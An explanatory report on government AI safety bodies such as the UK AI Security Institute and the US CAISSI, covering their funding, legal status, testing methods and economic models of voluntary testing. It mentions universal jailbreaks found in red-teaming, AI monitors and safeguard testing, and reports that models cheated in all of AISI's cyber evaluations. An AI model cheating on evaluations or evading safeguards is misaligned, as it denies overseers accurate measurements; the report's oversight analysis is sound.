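# Government-backed AI safety bodies and their influence on industry practice and funding

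## What these bodies are and how they can influence companies

A government-backed AI safety body is a publicly funded organisation that tests AI systems, writes guidance on them or funds work on their safety, whether or not it has legal powers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded of those that test models. Its US counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Governments in Europe, Asia, Canada and Australia have set up others since 2023.

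In industry, these bodies deal mostly with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. AISI and CAISI cannot compel these companies to do anything. They test a model before its public release (pre-deployment testing) with the developer's agreement (voluntary access), and the developer decides how to respond to the results. It is therefore unclear how much these bodies change what companies do or where AI safety funding goes.

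### How they differ from regulators, standards organisations, evaluators and funds

A regulator can order a company to act and penalise it for refusing. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) uses car safety as a contrast, where the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. AISI and CAISI run similar tests on AI models that companies have agreed to share, but they impose no requirements. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it is both a safety body and a regulator, enforcing part of the EU's AI Act.

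Standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical rules that firms may adopt, usually through committees that include those firms. The distinction between these organisations and government AI safety bodies is less clear in the US, because CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, and one of its tasks is to help industry write voluntary standards.

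Private evaluators, the firms and nonprofits that test models for developers, do the work closest to AISI's. The Associated Press noted that developers can limit these evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. Developers can do the same to a government tester that relies on voluntary access, but the government tester also has funding that does not come from the developer and staff who can see classified material. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November 2026 that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

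A state investment fund puts public money into companies, for a return or for industrial policy. The UK has also created one, the Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million to build up British AI companies rather than check models. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the unit shares a 2025 funding settlement with AISI.

### From Bletchley to the new names

The UK government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak used it to turn an existing taskforce on frontier AI into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the Biden administration announced a US institute the same week. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* traces the US institute to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*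 dates it to late 2024. The earlier date is better, since the institute already had a director and a consortium of companies in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their testing bodies.

Both founding institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025, the UK's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, a change his ministry, DSIT (2025), called a "reset". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Parliament that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also insisted that the institute's work "won't change". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to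 cybersecurity*, which quoted that remark, treated "safety" as a somewhat broader term, covering chatbot misinformation and effects on society.

Judging by the following months, the narrowing was slight. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director, lists two items that don't fit comfortably under weapons, hacking or crime: a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, and a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes work on AI's impact on economic activity.

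The US change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The original institute was meant to lead US work on AI safety and trust. CAISI would still test models and make voluntary agreements with developers, but its testing would be limited to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

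FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's primary role as "more or less the same", which is fair for its daily work, but its purpose changed. The focus areas NIST (2026) set out in March 2026 included the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China, alongside secure deployment.

In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. For now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that US law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The order gave CAISI its third name, CAISSI, which NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was using by 30 September. The mandate did not change.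 The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### The main bodies

The table lists eleven bodies in order of founding. The rows outside the UK and the US describe arrangements at launch, and their funding and staffing have probably changed since. A dash means no figure is given.

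| Body | Founded | Host | Money | Staff | Power to compel companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK: AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | About £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None |
| US: CAISSI | Announced November 2023 | Commerce Department, within NIST | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | Six small teams | None |
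| EU: AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | – | About 140 planned | Yes, over general-purpose models, under the AI Act |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | – | – | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with the government's media and technology agency | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre, from 2022 | – | None |
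| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | – | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT, within a state research institute | – | About 30 planned | None |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | – | – | None |
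| France: INESIA | January 2025 | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | – | – | None |
| China: China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No single ministry; a network of universities and state-linked institutes | – | – | None |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | – | None |

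### What the UK and US bodies cost

The published sums for AISI and CAISSI cover different lengths of time, but people often compare them directly. The UK's 2025 spending review allocated £240 million to AISI, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan from 2026-27 to 2029-30, Highways Magazine reported. Spread evenly over those four years, the £240 million comes to £60 million a year.

An opinion column in Mint put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and also mentioned the £240 million. The two figures most likely describe much the same money, the first for one year and the second for the whole settlement, so adding them would count it twice. The Associated Press put the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year, or about £60 million.

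On 24 October 2026, four days before its annual budget, the UK government announced a further £120 million for AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not give the period this sum covers. It would raise AISI's annual budget by nearly half if spread over four years, at £30 million a year, and almost triple it if spent in one.

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's own budget office, uses a slightly higher baseline of $11.0 million and presents the administration's request to raise it to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Even at $28 million, the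 centre would have about a third of AISI's annual funding.

### Legal footing

AISI is a directorate of its ministry. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, and a minister could rename it in a speech. CAISI is a research unit that answers to NIST's director, and as FedScoop noted, it lacks formal authorisation from Congress. An administration can reshape such a unit quickly. In October 2026 the White House planned to bring over three senior CAISI officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

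On 25 June 2026 the House Science, Space and Technology Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed amendments that would raise it to $100 million a year and lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers.

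The bill, one piece of the Great American AI Act, then stalled. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released the 269-page draft of the act on 4 June and later split it among several committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by 17 September none of the pieces that cleared the Science Committee had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte was talking of merging them into one bill for a December vote. In late November House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the next Congress sits on 3 January 2027, when any bills that have not passed will lapse, the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will control the new Congress, having won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,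 2026) gives their House margin as at least 259 to 173.

A three-year block on state laws about how developers build AI models has drawn more opposition than any other provision in the package. The committee vote suggests that the centre is not holding the package up. In February 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a separate bill to write the centre into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A new version under the next Congress therefore looks plausible.

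None of this would give the centre power over companies. Both bills have it develop voluntary standards. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers offer the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory and would generally allow a model's release only if the reviewers' recommendations were carried out. The National Security Agency, not the centre, would do the reviews, and the Commerce Department would write the rules.

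### Five channels of influence

A body that cannot give orders can still affect companies through testing, guidance and standards, research money, investment and purchasing, and international agreement.

Testing is the most direct of these. According to Beaumont, AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by the end of 2025. Testers report weaknesses privately, and the developer can fix them before or after release. Published results add a different pressure, because customers, journalists and rival firms can read them. Some tests do not need the company's consent, because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. The US centre has assessed at least two models from Chinese developers this way: DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that June. Such tests can affect a company's reputation and sales, but the testers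 do not get the inside information that a cooperating developer might supply.

Guidance influences companies more slowly. The US centre drafts a document, asks for comments and publishes a final version that nobody has to follow. Developers can help shape the text through their comments. According to NIST, one current draft, on measuring how much an AI system improves what people can do ("uplift"), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST has also published key practices for handling incidents during model training and evaluation. These documents affect industry practice if developers copy them into their own procedures, or if auditors, insurers and courts start to treat them as the normal standard of care. AISI also gives away Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations, and a company that builds its tests on Inspect adopts some of AISI's choices about how to test.

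Research grants influence companies indirectly. AISI's first Challenge Fund, which the UK government launched in March 2025, offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for work on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. The grants pay researchers to work on problems that developers may neglect, and companies can then use the results and hire the people trained. The amounts are tiny compared with a frontier developer's own spending, so the case for these grants depends on the money going to neglected topics.

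Governments also invest in AI companies and buy from them. A fund like the Sovereign AI Unit could attach safety conditions to its stakes, and a government department can refuse to buy a system that has not passed a test. In March 2026 the US centre agreed to help the General Services Administration, which runs much of federal procurement, with methods for assessing AI systems before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring their performance afterwards (NIST, 2026). This channel comes closest of the five to compulsion, since a supplier must meet the terms to get the contract. It does not give the government influence over companies that do not sell to it.

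International agreement can spread one country's methods to others and save developers from taking many different tests. The network that grew out of the Seoul summit is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members publish joint lists of good evaluation practice. The UK has also signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each including a commitment to work with AISI. But agreement between governments need not mean more pressure on companies. The US centre, CAISI, has been instructed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, so a US developer facing strict rules abroad might find it a useful ally.

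### The counterfactual problem

When a company fixes a flaw after a government test, the test is often not the reason for the fix.

Beaumont reported that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and a universal one works across many such requests. Suppose AISI finds one and the developer fixes it before release. The effect of the test depends on what would have happened if AISI had not existed. The developer's own testers might have found the same flaw a week later, in which case AISI saved a week. An outside researcher might have reported it after release. Or a criminal might have found it first, in which case the test prevented real harm. Readers can't tell from the published record which of these would have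 happened.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Say government testers report 40 flaws in a model, and the developer would have found a share *p* of them by itself before release. The tests then account for 40 × (1 − *p*) of the early fixes. If *p* is 0.9, that is 4. If *p* is 0.3, it is 28. (These numbers are invented. Beaumont gave no estimate of *p*, and did not break down how many of the flaws the developers closed.)

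The number of flaws that government testers find can also understate their influence. A developer that expects an outside test may search harder beforehand, leaving the testers little to find. The number can also overstate their influence, because a developer may cut back its own testing when the government does some of it for free. The testers then find more flaws, but the model is no safer.

Grants raise the same difficulty, since a researcher with an AISI grant might have found the money elsewhere. For testing, developers could narrow the range with little extra work by recording whether their own staff had already logged each flaw that a government tester reports. The share already logged would be a lower bound on *p*, because it would leave out flaws that the staff were about to find.

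## What economic theory predicts

The largest frontier developers let AISI or the US centre, CAISI, test their unreleased models, although no law requires it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI signed access agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, so the agreements covered all five major US developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Economists would treat each agreement as a trade and ask what the company gains and gives up.

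### What the company gains

The simplest gain for a company is free expert testing. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), government testers found a range of weaknesses in the filters that protect its Claude models against jailbreaks. One weakness led the company to restructure the safeguard rather than patch the individual flaw. In return, the testers gain knowledge from the work, which the UK AI Security Institute also uses to teach governments about AI's risks.

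A government test can also reassure customers and investors. A bank that wants to buy a model doesn't know how carefully the developer has checked it. The developer's assurances carry little weight because a careless developer would offer the same ones, but the results of an outside test are harder to fake.

Companies also cooperate in the hope of avoiding stricter law. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, argue that government status probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refuse face the prospect of stronger enforcement. In a March 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed a voluntary partnership in exchange for relief from the 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year (Lehane, 2025). The proposed incentives also included liability protection, an easier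 path to government contracts and strong protection for whatever the companies shared.

By July 2026 OpenAI was instead asking for a single national standard. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) supported compulsory audits and incident reporting, but proposed that federal experts, not the states, test the most advanced systems. By then OpenAI seems to have objected mainly to having many different state laws, more than to legislation itself.

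The May 2026 agreements came one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering a compulsory review of new models. That timing fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because companies don't negotiate such agreements in a day. Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make vetting mandatory. If they are right, a threat of compulsion would be more credible coming from Congress.

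Cooperation might even bring regulation closer, because a company that helps the government build a testing system makes it easier for a later Congress to require one. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how the June 2026 executive order sets up a voluntary framework with classified benchmarks, run by the National Security Agency, and a government-managed review window before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, tells clients that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

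Classified knowledge is the one gain that a company can't buy elsewhere. A developer needs to know which questions would help someone build a nuclear weapon in order to block them, and governments keep much of that information secret. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates harmful conversations from harmless ones. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company has since used it on real Claude traffic. The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported.

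### What the company gives up

Of the burdens of government testing, companies have fought most openly over delay. A draft of the June 2026 order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed version allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The actual delay may be shorter than these limits, because government testers can work while the company finishes its own checks.

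Leaks are rarer but could do more harm. A rival could learn what an unreleased model can do, and an attacker could learn how to get past its safeguards. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that companies may withhold information if an institute shares it too widely. She sorts information by sensitivity and concludes that, before a model's release, AISI and its US counterpart should not share its test results with the international network by default. After release, she places the same results in a grey area.

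Finally, the testers may find something embarrassing. Publishing a weakness brings bad press, and a written record that the company knew of it could hurt the company in court. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safe harbours to lower this risk: a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in some serious or bad-faith cases. The US government has taken the simpler approach of secrecy. By 10 September it had not released the testing framework it finalised in August, which does not require anyone to publish results or name the companies taking part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

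### The decision as an inequality

A company should accept testing when

*L* + *R* > *D* + *K*

Here *L* is the expected loss that testing avoids, from an undetected flaw or a stricter law. *R* is the gain in reputation minus the expected cost of embarrassment, so it can be negative. *D* is the cost of delay, and *K* is the expected cost of a leak.

Take a developer about to release a model. All the numbers that follow are invented.

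- Testers have a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw that the company's staff would miss and that would cost $200 million. That is worth $20 million. Refusing would also raise the chance of a law costing the company $500 million by two percentage points, which adds $10 million. So *L* is $30 million.
- A good result would bring in $9 million of extra business. A 10% chance of a $40 million embarrassment takes away $4 million, so *R* is $5 million.
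- Testing delays the release by ten days at $1.5 million a day, so *D* is $15 million.
- A 1% chance of a $500 million leak makes *K* $5 million.

The company compares $35 million with $20 million and accepts. It would accept any delay shorter than 20 days, so it would agree to a 14-day window but refuse one of 30 or 90 days. This is why negotiations over the length of the window matter.

If its rivals refuse testing, a day's delay costs the company more, say $3 million, because customers may sign up with a rival that launches in the meantime and stay there. Congress may also legislate because of the companies that refused, so the protection this company gets from cooperating is worth less, perhaps $4 million instead of $10 million. But being the only tested company is worth more, say $16 million instead of $9 million, if customers see the verdict. If the verdict stays private, both the extra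 business and the embarrassment disappear, and *R* is zero.

| | Verdict published | Verdict private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals also accept testing | $35m against $20m: accepts | $30m against $20m: accepts |
| Rivals refuse testing | $36m against $35m: barely accepts | $24m against $35m: refuses |

Publication matters most when the company's rivals stay out (the bottom row), because the company then takes part only for the chance to stand out. When everyone takes part, it agrees with or without publication.

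The effect reverses for a developer with weak safeguards. If the chance of embarrassment in the top row rises from 10% to 60%, *R* falls to minus $15 million, and the company refuses a published test ($15 million against $20 million) but still accepts a private one ($30 million against $20 million). Testers would probably also find more flaws, and if finding them were worth more than an extra $5 million to the company, it would accept a published test as well. Otherwise, testers can examine the models that most need testing only if the results stay private, and customers learn nothing from them.

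### When a public test lets safe companies stand out

The reputational gain depends on the kind of test. Economists call the underlying problem asymmetric information, because the seller knows the quality of the product and the buyer doesn't.

Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, study a company that can have a new product tested in public before launch. The product is either good or bad, the test gives a pass or a fail, and customers know how tough the test is. Two numbers describe it. Its expertise, κ, is the difference between a good product's chance of passing and a bad one's. Its toughness, τ, is the chance that a good product fails. If customers start with a belief π that the product is good, then after a pass their belief becomes

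(1 − τ)π / [(1 − τ)π + (1 − τ − κ)(1 − π)]

and after a fail it becomes

τπ / [τπ + (τ + κ)(1 − π)].

In Gill and Sgroi's model, customers hold different beliefs, but a simpler version is enough to show the mechanism. In it, all customers share one belief and will pay a price equal to it. When κ is 0.5, the most lenient test passes every good product and half the bad ones, while the strictest passes half the good products and none of the bad ones. The table gives the average price a company with a good product can expect.

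| Customers' starting belief | No test | Most lenient | Halfway | Strictest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

A company that customers distrust does best with the strictest test. The company may well fail, but a pass proves that its product is good. A company that customers already trust gains little from more proof, so it wants a test it is sure to pass. In this simple version, the best choice switches when customers see a 50% chance that the product is good. The halfway test is never the best choice, and Gill and Sgroi prove that the company always picks one of the extremes in their full model too.

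Another proven result is that any public test is better than no test for a company with a good product. A company with a bad product then has to take the test too, because refusing would reveal that its product is bad. This is the best theoretical reason to expect voluntary testing to spread without a law. However, it requires customers to see which companies refused, which they can't do under the confidential US framework.

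Customers soon find out whether a model writes good code, but they have almost no way to find out whether its safeguards would stop someone who wanted to make a pathogen. Gill and Sgroi's result favours a strict test when customers have little information of their own and start out sceptical. A newcomer whose safeguards are good but publicly doubted should therefore want the toughest examiner available, while an established company with a trusted name should want a gentle one. Lerner and Tirole, using a different model in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, similarly find that sponsors of more attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

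Frontier developers have some room to choose who evaluates their models, since they can go to AISI, the US centre or private evaluators. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns of the conflict of interest when developers pick and pay their own certifiers. Researchers have also studied this conflict in field experiments on auditors in other industries.

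All of this assumes that buyers care about the result. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification of AI systems, concedes that a label may change little if buyers don't care, and that the effect of labels in other sectors depended on market and policy conditions. The problem is worse for the risks that government bodies test. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers, but a company that bought the model for its call centre may not, so it has little reason to pay more for a model that passed the tests.

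Publishing every verdict also has a drawback. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, examine why certifiers, from scientific journals to rating agencies, seldom reveal whom they rejected. In their model, certifiers keep rejections secret because each seller prefers it, although sellers as a group would gain from compulsory transparency. Buyers may not gain, because a seller that fears a public rejection goes straight to an easier certifier, which leaves buyers knowing less about quality. For AI, a rule that AISI must publish every result could push developers towards weaker testers, or out of voluntary testing.

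### The capture argument

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Araujo and colleagues raise this concern about the early AI safety institutes.

The theory starts from the fact that testers need access only the developer can give. Safety evaluations are the institutes' core work, and Araujo and colleagues reasonably treat access before release as essential to testing the most advanced models while there is still time to add safeguards. Open-weight models are an exception, but the leading US developers do not release their strongest models that way.

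Because access is voluntary, a developer can withdraw it. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld its newest Claude model from AISI's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

The third step is that losing access would hurt the body. An institute that ministers fund to test frontier models will struggle to defend its budget if it cannot get access to them. This step is plausible but less certain, because AISI could still test models after release, and a public quarrel might win it legal powers.

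The conclusion from these premises is that staff will go easy on developers by softening a report, keeping a finding private or staying out of a debate on regulation. This is the weakest step in the argument, because staff may not act on their motives, and many of them joined because they worry about AI risk. Araujo and colleagues also think that a government institute is probably less open to capture than one that industry runs.

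A second route to capture does not depend on anyone softening a report. If voluntary testing seems to work, politicians may become less willing to pass binding rules. Companies would then benefit from the institutes' existence even if every report were scrupulous. In a 2025 letter, Lehane asked for almost exactly this exchange of voluntary testing for freedom from binding rules, though the request doesn't show that any government agreed.

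*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) models this temptation with a certifier that can take a bribe now but loses its future profits if consumers find out and stop trusting it. When the certifier cares too little about the future, it stays honest only if it discloses quality imprecisely, because a vaguer certificate is worth less to a producer who would like to buy one. For AISI, continued access would take the place of the bribe. The punishment would differ, because AISI is publicly funded and has no profits to lose. Ministers, Parliament and the press have to discipline it instead, and they can react only to what they can see.

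The main reply to the capture argument is that close contact makes the tests informative. Anthropic gave government testers early versions of its safeguards, internal documents, direct access to the filters' scores and several versions of each model, including some with no protection at all. A tester who sees only the finished product can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter blocked the attempt. With an unprotected version as well, the tester can measure the ability first and then the safeguard. Anthropic also reported that long collaboration, with daily contact at critical times, turned up more complex flaws than single evaluations would. The company has an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but its explanation makes sense even without relying on its reported results.

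The reply does not refute the argument because, in Gill and Sgroi's terms, contact raises a tester's expertise, while capture would lower its toughness. Both can happen together, so that testers become better at finding flaws but say less about them. The number of flaws they find therefore can't show whether capture has happened, and their public conduct is better evidence.

Araujo and colleagues suggest that the institutes protect themselves through transparency and leave regulation to other agencies. They also see a case for instead giving one agency both the expertise and the power to regulate, so that the rules are technically sound. However, transparency may lead weak developers to refuse a test because its results become public, as the worked example showed.

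Politics, as well as capture by industry, can threaten a safety body's independence. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up Anthropic equity to become CAISI director and lost the job four days after starting. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Most people who know enough to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that excludes them loses expertise. Excluding them because of a dispute with one company also brings politics into the testing.

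### When public money brings in private money

With grants, the question is whether a public pound adds a pound of research. Suppose that each public pound changes private spending by *c* pounds. A grant of *G* then raises total spending by *G*(1 + *c*). If *c* is negative, public money crowds out private money, and at minus 1 it adds nothing. If *c* is positive, it crowds private money in. AISI's first £5 million Challenge Fund would have added £3 million if *c* were −0.4 and £7.5 million if it were 0.5. (Both values are invented.)

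Government grants are likely to crowd out private funding when they pay for work that someone already wanted to fund. A frontier developer needs to stop jailbreaks to protect its own business, so a grant for that work may save the developer money. Charitable funders may also move to other topics once a government takes over the one they were funding.

A shortage of qualified researchers can also prevent government funding from increasing the amount of research, even though total spending rises. In a field with 100 qualified researchers, each paid £100,000 a year, an extra £2 million from the government may simply raise pay to £120,000 if nobody new can enter the field. Spending would then grow by a fifth while the amount of research stayed the same. Grants that train new researchers avoid this problem, but they take time to work.

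Crowding in is more likely when the results are widely useful but not profitable for any company, because no company would have paid for them alone. A free tool such as AISI's Inspect lowers the cost of every later project that uses it. It may also reduce private spending on toolkits, which would look like crowding out in the accounts even if researchers spent the savings on better tests. A government award can act as a certificate of quality. Private funders who cannot judge a proposal may follow a government panel that can, but the award is informative only if the panel turns down weak proposals.

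Governments can also pay for better testing instead of research. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to study how a government could encourage auditors to invest in new ways of testing AI systems. It assumes that auditors may not develop these methods unprompted, in which case public money should add to what they would do on their own.

### Predictions to check against the evidence

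1. Developers agree to testing more readily when a compulsory law looks likely, and less readily when the threat fades.
2. Longer testing windows produce more refusals, especially when a rival is close to a release.
3. Developers accept private tests more readily than published ones, and the difference is largest for those with weak safeguards.
4. Testers with deep access find serious flaws that testers of the public product miss.
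5. If capture has happened, a body's reports are milder about developers whose cooperation it needs than about those whose models it can download. A difference in tone would not be enough, because the models may differ in quality.
6. A good published result raises sales or investment mainly where the buyer would bear the cost of a failure.
7. Grants add the most research where applicants had no other offer of money. If most applicants who narrowly miss a grant carry on with other funding, the grants are largely replacing private money.

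## Records of government tests and the changes companies made

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Much less is public about what companies changed afterwards. Most of the detail comes from two blog posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025. Neither post lists every flaw that testers reported and what became of each.

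### How a pre-deployment test works

A test begins with an agreement between the public body and the developer. The US institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and planned to work with its UK counterpart on feedback to both companies, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them. In late 2024 they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI.

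The Trump administration later had both agreements rewritten to reflect its directives to the centre, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The rewritten agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do other research with the companies, as do the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced on 5 May 2026. NIST calls the changes companies make as a result "voluntary product improvements".

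AISI's arrangements look more like research partnerships. It signed a new memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. On the day of NIST's announcement, it also announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI.

The developer then gives the testers a version of the model, and its choice of version limits what they can learn. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, as Anthropic did. For tests in 2025, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also switched off some protections, including the system that bans abusive accounts, so that AISI could test one component at a time.

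Testers sometimes get an unfinished model. AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, alongside two other Anthropic models, to see whether it would misbehave in simulated scenarios (AISI). A developer can still change the model after the snapshot, so the test doesn't fully describe the model customers receive.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how the institute tests AI models. The easiest tests to run are sets of questions or hacking puzzles that a computer can grade. In longer tasks, the model writes something like a laboratory procedure, which AISI grades against a rubric and sometimes tries out in a real laboratory. In agent tasks, the model works alone in a simulated environment. For hacking, this is usually a cyber range, a simulated company network that the model has to break into. Specialists also attack the models' safeguards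 by hand (red-teaming), and some studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

The score also depends on how much effort the testers put in. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the software that lets a model use tools, and the same model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. A developer or an attacker with more time could presumably go further, so a government test gives a lower bound on a model's abilities. Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

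The developer sees the results first. While AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards, staff from both organisations met about once a week. In the US, evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce. The public gets the least information. AISI has named models when publishing hacking results, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, but the Trends Report compares the safeguards of anonymous systems, so customers can't tell from it which companies have weak safeguards. AISI says it wanted to show trends rather than compare developers.

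The company then decides what to do. It can repair the flaw, retrain the model, add monitoring, postpone the launch or do nothing.

### What AISI found in two years of testing

The Trends Report sums up AISI's tests of more than 30 systems, mainly language models released between 2022 and October 2025. The table gives some of its main measures.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
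| Success on hacking tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Length of hacking task that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes in early 2023 | Over an hour by mid-2025 |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
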